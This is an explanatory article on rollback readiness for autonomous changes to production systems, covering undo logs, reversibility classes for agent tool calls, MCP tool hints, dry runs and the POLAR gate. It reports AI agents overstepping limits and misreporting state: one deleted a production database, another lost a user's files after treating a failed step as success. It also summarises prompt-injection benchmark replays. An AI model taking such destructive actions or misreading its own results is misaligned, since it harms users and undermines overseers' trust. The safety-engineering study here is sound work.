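# Rollback verification and rollback readiness for autonomous changes to production systems

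## What a rollback is and why an autonomous change needs one

A rollback returns a computer system, or the changed part of it, to an earlier state. Engineers need rollbacks most on production systems, the live systems that users or other systems depend on, such as a bank's payment service. The executor is the program that carries out a change. It can be a fixed script, a deployment pipeline (the chain of tools that tests and installs new software) or an AI agent (a language model that issues commands, reads the results and picks the next command). A change is autonomous when the executor makes it without a person approving each step.

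Changes cause many of the failures in live systems. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* (2020) identifies change as the main cause of reliability problems in its Azure cloud, apart from small hardware failures. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) cites studies that attribute roughly 20% to 50% of outages to operator mistakes.

The usual kinds of change affect different parts of a system. New code replaces the program itself. A configuration change alters a setting that the program reads, such as a time limit. A schema change alters the structure of a database, for instance by adding a column to a table. An infrastructure change creates, resizes or deletes the machines and networks that the program runs on. Somebody may also type a one-off repair command during an incident. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes*, a guideline from Amazon's cloud business,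 warns against manual infrastructure changes because a team cannot properly track or revert them.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to how hard it is to reverse. On Azure, a disk can be attached to a virtual machine while it runs, but switching the same machine from the "standard" type to "spot" means destroying it and building another. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave both tasks to four early agents built on GPT-4-generation models. Three of them had to work through the switch step by step and failed to save an image of the old machine, which a rollback would also have needed.

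### Four ways to deal with a bad change

People use "rollback" loosely, and it helps to keep four operations apart.

A rollback, in the strict sense, restores an earlier state. For example, if a new version of a shop's website shows wrong prices, the team reinstalls the version that worked. Microsoft defines the target as the "last known good" state, the last healthy state before the deployment, and notes that this is not always the previous version. The simplest rollback is an inverse action, a single action that exactly restores what another action changed.

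Restoring from backup replaces current data with an earlier copy. A team that restores Sunday night's backup on Monday afternoon recovers its damaged tables but loses the orders placed since the backup.

Compensation offsets an effect without erasing it. If the shop charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the extra charge and the refund both stay on the bank statement. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* explains why programs often have to compensate instead of restoring the old data. Other users may have changed the same data in the meantime, so writing the old values back would overwrite their work. Business rules can also prevent a full reversal, as when a traveller who cancels a flight is not entitled to the whole fare.

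Fix-forward repairs a bad change with a further change. For example, a shop that has published a wrong tax rate publishes the right one and leaves the rest of the release alone. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, gives a strong reason to fix forward. When dozens of changes follow one another quickly, going back to an old version also removes the bug fixes and security patches that arrived in between. However, a fix made this way can be rushed. Microsoft accepts that an emergency fix may need a much shorter bake time, the period for which a team watches a change before accepting it, so the repair can get less scrutiny than the change that failed. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) treats the choice between rollback and fix-forward as a decision to accept a risk. On this view, an agent may prepare the options, but a responsible person makes the choice.

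### A timeout and a column

Suppose an AI agent maintains the order service of an online shop, and too many parcels are going astray. The agent makes two changes. It edits one line of configuration to raise the timeout for address lookups from 3 seconds to 8. It also adds a `delivery_note` column to the orders table and deploys a version of the service that lets customers write where the courier should leave the parcel.

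The timeout is easy to reverse if the agent kept the old value, 3. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), on agents that modify themselves, describes the difference this makes. A platform that kept the old value can restore it, and the mistake affects only the traffic served in the meantime. If the old value is gone, somebody has to regenerate it, and the replacement then has to pass the gate, the same check on proposed changes that let the mistake through.

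The column is harder to roll back. A minute after the agent creates it, the column is still empty, and dropping it restores the old structure exactly. By evening, thousands of customers have typed notes into it, and dropping it would delete those notes. freeCodeCamp's *How to Manage Blue-Green Deployments on AWS ECS with Database Migrations* lists dropping a column among the changes that are destructive by nature. Restoring the morning's backup would lose both the notes and the day's orders.

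The agent could leave the column in place and reinstall only the old code. That often works, because the old code doesn't use the new column. But if the agent made the column compulsory with no default value, every new order fails because the old code doesn't supply a note. Changes to data formats can cause a similar problem. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes a new version that starts compressing what it writes to disk. Once it has written anything, the old version cannot read the data, so rollback is no longer possible. Whether the shop can reverse its new column therefore depends on when it tries, how the column was declared, and which code is running.

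### The cycle around a change

A careful executor goes through the same five steps for either change.

1. *Check for a way back.* The agent can read the present timeout and has permission to write it, so it has a way back. For the column it must first establish what would happen to the notes.
2. *Record the state.* The executor saves what the undo will need: the number 3, and for the database perhaps a snapshot, a saved copy of the state at a known moment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) asks of any snapshot what it contains and which effects escaped it. An e-mail telling customers about the new notes field is in no snapshot.
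3. *Act*, preferably on a canary first, a small part of the system that receives the change early so that the team can compare it with the rest.
4. *Validate.* The executor looks for a regression, a worsening that the change caused. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, recommends specifying the limits, the measurements that reveal a breach, the rollback action and the time allowed for it.
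5. *Keep or undo.* If the canary is healthy the executor extends the change to the rest. If it is not, the executor goes back and then validates again, because an undo is itself a change to a live system.

If something goes wrong in the last three steps, there is still a choice about what to do, but a mistake in the first two can remove that choice, because nobody can save the old value once it has been overwritten.

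Google runs a version of this cycle, described by Papapanagiotou and colleagues, for agents that respond to incidents. An agent cannot run its own scripts on production, so it submits a plan to a separate control program. That program performs a dry run (a prediction of the outcome that alters nothing), confirms that the action belongs to an open incident and checks for conflicting actions already under way. Afterwards it polls the infrastructure to see whether the action succeeded. If the incident continues, the agent investigates again and tries something else. In Google's scheme, the agent would undo its own harmful actions only at full autonomy, a level above those at which it now works.

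### Being ready and knowing it

Rollback readiness means that the saved state, permissions, procedure and time a rollback needs are all in place before the change. Rollback verification means checking that they are, by inspection, simulation or an actual trial. A team can be ready without having verified it, since a backup that nobody has ever restored may still be sound. The more common worry is that the backup is faulty and the team doesn't know it.

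Rollback readiness usually takes more than one saved file. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for a tested procedure rather than "an informal instruction to restore a prior prompt". Its recovery package may include the earlier configuration, the versions of the tools the agent calls, the format of the agent's stored memory, traffic routing and any migration steps. Microsoft also lists keys and secrets. If the shop's agent reinstalls last week's code but the database password has changed since then, the service still won't work.

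Reading a change is not enough to establish whether it can be rolled back safely. AWS describes servers that signal to each other every five seconds that they are running. If an engineer changes that one number to ten, servers still on the old version receive no signal for more than five seconds during the deployment, treat the updated servers as dead and close the connections. The same failure occurs during a rollback, when both versions are again running. Because such faults are hard to spot in code or design documents, Amazon's teams try both the upgrade and the downgrade in a test environment.

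Whether a change can be rolled back can also depend on the interface used to make it. The cloud host Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but the same deletion made through its API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explained this difference for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after an agent deleted a customer's production database through the API. Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions.

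### Why autonomy raises the stakes

An agent can act faster than anyone can review. The deletion on Railway took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the blast radius (how much of a system and how many users an action could harm) to grow with agents' speed and scale. They also report that engineering organisations want up to four times as many code changes as before, and argue that reviewing that many changes line by line leads tired reviewers to approve code they have not read.

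Review was already incomplete before agents deployed their own changes. *Soei* (2026), on keeping records of what coding agents do, reports that about one in four episodes in which an agent changed code ended unverified, although every episode had a person at the end of it. That person could still rerun the work and catch the fault. An agent that merges and deploys by itself removes that chance, so the system has to rely more on rollback and less on inspection.

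The other loss is improvisation, since operators have always got out of trouble by means nobody planned, such as a colleague who remembers the old setting or a copy on somebody's laptop. Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. Railway has an interest in that account, since its interface accepted the deletion with no undo. But Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different case. A coding agent tried to create a folder, failed, took the failure for success and then lost a user's files by moving them one after another into the folder that did not exist. When asked to reverse this, it looked for the files where it believed it had put them. Vanlightly wants recovery mechanisms that do not depend on the agent's account of events, because an agent that has lost track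 of the real state cannot be relied on to restore it.

Autonomous changes remove the pause in which a person used to notice a problem and improvise a fix, so whatever that person would have used has to exist before the change is made. This is true even if agents make no more mistakes than people, who cause many outages themselves according to Brown and Patterson's figures.

### From database transactions to undo for operators

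The practice of recording how to undo a step before anyone needs to undo it comes from databases. A transaction is a group of operations that either all take effect or none do. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes how a log makes this possible. Each undoable action also writes a record of the old value and the new one, and the system cancels the transaction by working backward through those records. Gray compares the log to the string Theseus unwound on his way into the Labyrinth and followed back out. He advises keeping the log on storage that survives failures, because the system can't undo the transaction if the log is lost.

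A database can undo a transaction cleanly before it commits, that is, becomes final, because until then the database hides the results from everyone else and nobody has acted on them. After the commit, Gray allowed only a further, compensating transaction, and he held the same view 25 years later in The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006). Most production changes are not hidden in this way. For example, customers begin typing into the shop's new column as soon as the service offers it.

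Gray illustrated the difficulty with a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels with separate companies and then has to cancel the trip. He proposed that each completed booking return the name and details of the transaction that would compensate for it, which the travel agent's system would log. If all else failed, the compensating transaction could send a person a message asking for help.

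Brown and Patterson extended undo from the database to the whole machine and made it available to the machine's operators. Their method has three steps, Rewind, Repair and Replay. Rewind restores a snapshot of everything on disk, including the operating system. The operator then repairs whatever was wrong. Replay reruns the requests users made after the snapshot, now on the repaired system, which preserves later work that restoring a backup would lose. A program in front of the server logs these requests as users make them, because a log of how the server handled them would be of little use if the server was faulty at the time.

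They built this for an e-mail store and tested it with 10,000 simulated users. Logging added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to a typical session, and they estimated that a 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of logs. Rewinding took 590 seconds. Replay ran at about 1.3 times the speed at which requests had arrived, so half an hour of peak traffic would take about 23 minutes to replay, and rewinding and replaying together would take slightly longer than the half hour being repaired. The storage system's built-in restore took only 8 seconds, but it destroyed all later snapshots, so an operator who had rewound by mistake could not reverse it. The experiment measured overhead and speed without human operators, so it did not show how much such a tool helps people in a real emergency.

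*Planarian* (2026) applies both lines of work to AI agents. It takes snapshots of the agent's local files and processes, and it records a compensating action for each change to a remote service, much as Gray had proposed for the travel agent. A rollback restores the local snapshot and runs the recorded compensations. The system adds 3% overhead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that this approach depends on those compensations existing and succeeding.

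*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents' memory and state, found only 27 with any rollback mechanism. That count includes systems that can only revert a fact in the agent's own memory. Even fewer can reverse a payment or a deletion in the outside world. The survey attributes this gap to systems not recording, as they act, the information they would need to undo the action later.

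## Which actions can be undone

Whether somebody can undo an action depends on its arguments (which file, which row, which recipient), the state of the system around it, and who will perform the recovery and with what permissions. Deleting a file, for example, does much more harm when no copy exists. A list that always marks reading and editing a setting as reversible and deleting as irreversible can therefore be wrong about a particular action.

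### The definition from automated planning

Automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, has an exact definition of reversibility. In *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021) describe a state as a list of variables with their values. An action has a precondition, the values that must hold before it can run, and effects, the values it sets. Running action *a* in state *s* produces the state *a*(*s*). The action is reversible in *s* if some sequence of actions *π* leads back to *s*, so that *π*(*a*(*s*)) = *s*.

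This sequence, called the reverse plan, can contain several actions. Suppose a truck drives from A to B along a one-way road. It can't turn back, but if one-way roads also lead from B to C and from C to A, it can return in two drives. If no route leads from B to A, the drive is irreversible.

Now suppose that a truck may enter a place only when the place is free. The drive to B works whenever B is free, but the drive back fails if another truck is standing at C. Chrpa and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a single reverse plan works from every starting state only if it involves no variables beyond those in the action's precondition. Deleting a virtual machine doesn't meet this requirement when the only way back is to create another one, because creating one requires the cloud provider to have a machine of that size available, and deletion has no such precondition.

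A later paper, *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, distinguishes an action schema, such as "load a package onto a truck", from a ground action, which names the package, the truck and the place. For an AI agent, the schema corresponds roughly to a tool's name and the ground action to one call with its arguments. A schema is reversible only if every ground action made from it is. Loading is reversible because unloading the same package from the same truck at the same place always undoes it. A tool that runs any database command is not reversible, because one call may read a price and another may delete the price table.

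Morak and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide the question for schemas in general. An algorithm exists for a fixed set of objects, but its memory use can grow exponentially with the size of the description. A live system is also far harder to describe completely than a few trucks, so people usually list by hand the calls they consider reversible.

The planning definition has two further gaps when applied to production systems. It allows a reverse plan to use any action in the model, even one the agent doesn't have permission to perform. It also assumes that the reverse plan starts from the state the action left, with no changes by anyone else in the meantime.

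### Five classes and three requirements

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) addresses both gaps with Reversibility Classes, five labels for an agent's tool calls.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no outside state | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing the exact prior state back | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget |
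| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access rights, credentials and availability | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. The label only stops the agent from taking it unasked.

R1, the class that permits a true rollback, has three requirements. Waghmare and Sufi judge these requirements relative to the principal, the person or program whose existing permissions the recovery would rely on.

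1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, holds the full prior state.
2. The principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log that lists every old value may meet only the first requirement. An agent that can revoke a colleague's access but cannot grant it fails the second, however good its records are. The online shop's `delivery_note` column meets all three while it is empty but fails the third once customers use it.

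It is hard to say exactly what the third requirement covers. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate message to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because the recipients may already have read it. If a change only triggers a notification, they classify the change and ignore the notification. They accept that a reviewer who counts every notification will assign higher classes. Even the shop's longer timeout is debatable, because some customers may have waited up to five seconds longer before the agent restored the old value.

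The scheme is conservative. Each tool starts with a base class that reflects its broadest use, and rules lower the class for particular arguments. A rule should lower the class only when it recognises a form known to be safe. Checking for dangerous words is not enough, because a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads but can call a function that writes. If arguments are missing or unfamiliar, the base class stays in place, and when a call has several effects, the worst one sets the class. A tool with no record and no trusted description of its own is R4.

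An organisation can also lower an action's class by saving state before the action runs. Overwriting a private file that has no version history may be R4, but it becomes R1 if the surrounding system copies the file beforehand. The organisation must declare what it will save, how it will restore it and how long it will keep it, and the system must confirm the copy before the call runs. If the copy fails, the call returns to R4 and the gate holds it back. A copy of one file cannot lower the class of a payment or of a change to another file, and no saved copy lowers the class of a disclosure.

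The classifier checks only that this declaration and confirmation exist. It does not make the backup or test whether it can be restored. Waghmare and Sufi's 738 checks of their rules all passed, but they had derived the expected answers from the same rules. The checks therefore show that the software applies the rules as written, but not that the rules are correct.

### What tools declare about themselves

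Taking labels from the tool's own description is less work. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between the application that runs the agent (the host) and the servers that offer tools. Since March 2025, servers have been able to annotate each tool with four hints: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only additive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. A host should assume the worst about a tool without hints. The protocol's maintainers warn that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so a host must not rely on hints from servers it has no reason to trust (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

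Even accurate hints don't show whether an action can be undone. Deleting a record counts as destructive even if the provider keeps it recoverable for 48 hours, and publishing a post counts as additive even though it can't be withdrawn from people who have already read it.

Waghmare and Sufi compared the classes in their registry of 536 tools on 20 servers with classes derived from the tools' hints. They had drafted the registry's classes with AI assistance, and they found comparable hints for 481 of the tools. In the conversion, read-only tools became R0, and any other tools that reach outside systems became R4. Of the rest, additive tools became R1 and destructive ones R3. The hint-based class differed from the registry's for 118 tools, about a quarter. It was higher for 85 and lower for 33. All 13 compensable tools were classified differently because no combination of hints can indicate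 compensation.

If a gate consults a person at R2 or above, using the hints instead of the registry would change the outcome for 61 tools, adding a prompt for 41 and removing one for 20. The registry labels ten of those 20 irreversible, while their hints describe them as read-only. The registry is itself a draft, so the 118 disagreements do not show which source is right.

Many servers give no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the protocol's official registry and got 195 to run. Those 195 servers had 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set. Every server annotated either all of its tools or none, which suggests that missing hints reflect the server author's habits and are weak evidence about the particular tool.

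Hints have little effect even where they exist. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of servers and hosts and estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive hint (95% interval 43% to 88%). Another 20% have only the hint. In 39 of 41 open-source hosts, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Some of these hosts already prompt the user before ordinary calls, and the rest don't prompt at all.

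Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every host prompted for approval unless a tool's annotations marked it as safe. They paired the destructive tools in their sample with 25 applications. The share of pairs in which a call runs without any enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%, and the remaining pairs would involve destructive tools annotated as safe. Users would also be interrupted more often. Among tools that an automated search had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. A missing annotation is therefore a reasonable basis for requesting approval, but a "safe" annotation from an unknown server is weak evidence that a call doesn't need a rollback path.

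### How far a reviewer agreed with the labels

Human review did not settle the labels either. Sufi reviewed 150 tools from the registry, including every tool labelled R1 or R2, and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower.

Sufi mostly agreed with the labels at the two ends of the scale, matching 28 of 34 at R0 and 30 of 34 at R4, but matched only 17 of the 80 rated tools in between. Of the 31 tools that the registry called restorable, Sufi left one in that class and moved the other 30 to higher classes. The reasons included different assumptions about whether outsiders had seen the change and who could perform the recovery, which are two of the three requirements for R1.

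The review is weak evidence about accuracy because Sufi co-authored the scheme and, for 139 of the ratings, approved an AI's proposals in batches. At least one proposal was wrong. The AI suggested R0 for a browser search tool, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about letting agents take restorable actions on their own, because R1 was the label least often kept.

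### What the classes would have stopped

To estimate how a gate would affect an agent's work, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted the calls that the gate would have paused for approval. The runs came from two benchmarks, one covering attacks on agents and the other customer service. In 949 runs, an attacker had planted an instruction in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

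The gate supplements the classes with a session rule. Once the agent has read data, any call that could send data out counts as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. The gate would have paused all 29 harmful actions, while asking before every write would have paused 18. The 11 additional cases all depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak rather than an ordinary read. The improvement therefore comes from the session rule, and grading actions by reversibility adds little.

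Grading did not reduce the number of approvals either. Over the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have required 1,904 approvals and the simple rule 1,895, or about 1.6 per run each. Of the 770 such runs that originally succeeded, 119 would have finished without an approval prompt under the gate and 118 under the simple rule. A gate that required approval only for high-severity actions would have needed 1,087 approvals, but it would have paused only 9 of the 29 harmful actions.

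In the replay, saving state beforehand removed only one approval prompt from the ordinary runs and 14 from the runs under attack. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met the conditions for a saved copy, and all 15 restored exactly in a simulation. Classing these 15 as restorable (R1) lets them go ahead without a prompt, even when an attacker caused them. The replay could not show what people would have approved or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

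### When restoring the old state destroys later work

Suppose a page of operating notes gives the shop's lookup timeout as 3 seconds and, in a separate paragraph, the on-call engineer's telephone number. An agent saves a copy of the page and changes the timeout to 8 seconds. An hour later, a colleague corrects the telephone number. The agent's edit turns out to be a mistake, so the executor restores the saved copy. The page gives the timeout as 3 seconds again, but the colleague's correction is lost. A check that compares the page with its state before the agent's edit finds them identical and reports success.

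Waghmare and Sufi tried this pattern on four small test files with three recovery methods. The first restored the whole snapshot. The second restored it only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's change from everyone else's. Each result below held for all four files.

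| Later edit by someone else | Restore the snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later edit lost | No rollback; later edit kept | Agent's edit removed; later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit lost | No rollback; later edit kept | No rollback; later edit kept |

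Where the table shows no rollback, the file stays as it is and a person has to fix it. In a fourth scenario, the system could not save a copy beforehand, so the call fell back to R4 and the edit did not run.

The same problem appeared in Git, a program that records successive versions of files as commits. The registry labels making a commit as R1 and lists a command called a soft reset as the way to undo it. This worked for ordinary commits. When a colleague had committed after the agent, however, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the tip of the history and left the agent's in place. The reset also failed when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the joining of two lines of work. The files came back, but the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress did not. The R1 label is therefore correct only under conditions that the registry had not stated.

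In SQLite, dropping a newly created table restored the original structure. If somebody had added a row to the table in the meantime, dropping it also deleted that row, even though the database then matched its original state exactly. SQLite's ROLLBACK command could not undo changes to existing rows, because the tool had already committed them by the time it returned. A conditional update worked better because it restored the saved value only if the row had not changed since the tool's change, so it did not overwrite later edits.

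Closing a browser tab was the clearest case of one command with several outcomes. When the tab contained unsaved text in a plain text box, Waghmare and Sufi could recover the text by reopening the tab in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. They operated Safari differently from the other two, so the browser may not be the only cause of the difference. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers.

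These trials used a few artificial examples that Waghmare and Sufi chose to test particular claims. The later edits also came one at a time, so nobody was writing during the rollback. The trials prove that these failures can happen but don't estimate how often.

### Where the definitions disagree

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes to work out what an agent can salvage when a user changes a request halfway through. An idempotent action needs no undo, a reversible one has an exact inverse, a compensable one has a remedy that leaves an acceptable state, and an irreversible one has no practical remedy. ("Idempotent" usually describes an action that is safe to repeat, such as setting the timeout to 8 twice, but the paper uses it only for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file.) None of the four classes is equivalent to R3, so an action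 that only an administrator can reverse has no obvious place in the scheme.

Whether a sent e-mail can be undone depends on the definition. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put an e-mail to outsiders in R4 because the recipients already have the contents. A correction repairs nearly all the damage if the e-mail gave the wrong time for a dinner, but almost none if it contained a customer's medical records. R4 is the safer default for an agent that can't reliably tell such cases apart.

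Zhai and colleagues prove that once a compensable action conflicts with the new request, no algorithm can avoid compensating for it. This follows directly from how they define the classes. Their experiments used simulated tools with the classes already assigned, so they did not test whether anyone could classify real tools correctly.

Graded scales can be more permissive than the planning definition. If a planning model includes the customer's bank statement, a charge that the shop can only refund counts as irreversible. Under a graded scheme, the charge is compensable, and the agent may make it within an approved budget. In one of the SQLite trials, dropping a table with automatic row numbering left an empty internal table behind, which rules out exact restoration but would matter to almost nobody. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives each action a score between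 0 and 1.

The yes-or-no answer can also be too generous. If a planning model has no variable for who has read a public post, deleting the post restores the modelled state, so publishing counts as reversible. The answer can also be too generous because it ignores what undoing an action costs. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent whose actions each cost 1 unit, except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart may succeed, or fail because the item has just sold out. The agent can return to its previous state with one further action, removing the item in the first case or searching again in the second, so undoing the step never costs more than 1.

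Once an ordered item has shipped, the agent can get back to a full cart only by returning the item, searching again and adding it again, which costs 12 units if everything goes well. But the item may sell out just before the agent adds it, forcing another search, and this can happen any number of times. The agent will succeed eventually if it keeps trying, so a yes-or-no test counts the order as reversible with a guarantee, even though the recovery cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest letting an agent act alone only where the worst-case cost of recovery is within an acceptable limit. With a limit of 5 units, this agent could fill the cart by itself but would need a person's approval to place the order.

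## Checking for a way back before acting

A gate that lets an agent make only changes it can reverse, or reverse within a cost limit, needs evidence about each action before it runs. Five kinds of evidence are in use, and they support different conclusions.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Declared inverse | Somebody has named an action that should undo this one | Whether the undo works in the present state |
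| Search for an inverse | A sequence of steps leads back, according to a model of the tools | Whether the model matches the real system |
| Dry run | The system would accept the command | Whether anything can undo it |
| Simulation | What the action would probably do to other parts of the system | Whether the real system behaves like the replica |
| Learned estimate | How often the system has returned to its old state after similar actions | What happens in unfamiliar situations |

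### Declared inverses and dry runs

A developer declares which action reverses each tool's effects, and the gate blocks any action without a declared undo. Looking up the declaration takes almost no time. STRATUS, a team of AI agents that repairs cloud failures, uses this check. However, the declared undo may be wrong or may work only under certain conditions, like the soft reset that removed a colleague's commit from Git.

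A dry run tests the command itself. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of machines, offers one for requests that create, change or delete objects. The server checks permissions, validates the fields, merges the change with the existing object and returns the object it would have stored, without storing it. Some clusters also send requests to outside programs for checking. If one of these programs might cause side effects and doesn't support dry runs, the server rejects the dry run.

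Kubernetes' design document, *KEP-576* (2018), gives the purpose of a dry run as finding out whether a request would have succeeded and what it would have done. A dry run doesn't check whether the change could be reversed, so if an agent proposes to delete the online shop's only copy of a configuration, the dry run succeeds just as it would if there were ten copies.

Other dry runs check less. AWS's *Testing your permissions* describes one for its encryption-key service that verifies only the caller's permissions and the command's parameters. The option documented in AWS's *dryRun* checks only permissions. Both return an error even when the real command would succeed, so the executor has to read the error type to learn whether the check passed.

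An executor can learn more by also dry-running the undo. If the shop keeps its lookup timeout in Kubernetes, a dry run of setting it back to 3 seconds confirms that the agent has permission to make that change, because Kubernetes applies the same permission rules to dry runs and real requests. This doesn't work for a deletion, because the undo would be to create the object again, and a dry run of that fails while the original still exists. The executor could try creating a copy under another name, but that wouldn't show whether it had saved the right contents.

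Previews can also be inaccurate. Terraform, which builds infrastructure from a written description, lists the changes it expects to make before making them. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that listed two changes when Terraform made only one, because Terraform had to reread some data during the change and found it unchanged. That mistake is harmless, but a gate that estimates the blast radius from such a plan would overestimate it.

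### Searching for an inverse with POLAR

POLAR, the system from Kang and colleagues that scores actions between 0 and 1, uses declared relations between tools to work out a possible way to undo an action. Its ontology, a structured description of things and their relations, has two layers. In the first, a person records how to reverse the effects of each tool that changes something. The second holds the current state, such as whether an order has shipped. POLAR rebuilds this second layer at every turn from the database and the record of executed calls, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of events.

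Each entry in the first layer belongs to one of five tiers. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the entry.

| Tier | What the entry declares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses the action | *w* |
| T2 | The action is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates for the action at a known loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
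| T4 | The action uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

POLAR starts with the last proposed call and works backward, looking up a reverse step for each one. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The gate blocks the agent if that score is below 0.80 or if any call has no reverse step.

Suppose the shop's agent wants to make three changes to an order, with weights invented for this example:

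1. It switches the parcel to express delivery. Another tool switches it back exactly (T1, *w* = 1), so the score is 1.00.
2. It changes the delivery address. The agent can change it back until the parcel leaves the warehouse (T2, *w* = 0.99). The parcel is still there, so the score is 0.99.
3. It cancels the courier's collection slot. The agent can book another for a fee (T3, *w* = 0.95, loss = 0.10), so the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

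The way back is to book a new slot, restore the old address and return the parcel to standard delivery. Its weakest step scores 0.855, so the gate lets the agent proceed. If the parcel had already left, the second step would score 0 and the gate would block the sequence. The gate would also block the sequence if a larger booking fee, with a loss of 0.20, lowered the third step's score to 0.76.

A way back gets the score of its weakest step, so losses don't add up. Ten cancelled slots score 0.855, the same as one, although the shop pays ten fees. POLAR does calculate a cumulative loss, but uses it only to choose between ways back that have already passed the check.

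The version of POLAR that Kang and colleagues tested also checks conditions against the state before the actions, without working out the state they would leave. In the example, choosing express delivery might send the parcel out immediately and make the address change irreversible, but POLAR would have checked while the parcel was still in the warehouse. POLAR also never runs the reverse steps, and Kang and colleagues call the sequence a hypothesis rather than proof that recovery will succeed. The gate can also wrongly approve a call if the person lists an inverse for the tool but forgets that the tool also sends an e-mail.

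### What POLAR's test scores measure

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They tested six fairly small models in all three domains, attempting 150 runs of each of the 18 combinations with the gate and 150 without it. The table shows each model's average airline reward without the gate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much the reward changed with it.

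| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Airline change | Retail change | Telecoms change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

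Reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker agents improved and the two stronger ones got worse. Some runs ended in technical errors, so Kang and colleagues also compared only the runs that finished both with and without the gate. In that comparison, the 95% interval was clearly above zero in four combinations and below zero in another four. Some combinations had few usable pairs, such as Gemini in retail, with only 31 out of 150.

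Further runs with Qwen3 8B on airline tasks cast doubt on whether the search helps. The airline ontology has no T1 entries, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number and so never restores the old state exactly. When Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to T1, it found no way back for any change and blocked nearly all of them. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of experiments. The intervals overlap, so searching was not measurably better or worse than blocking nearly every change. Blocking probably helped because a weak agent makes so many wrong changes.

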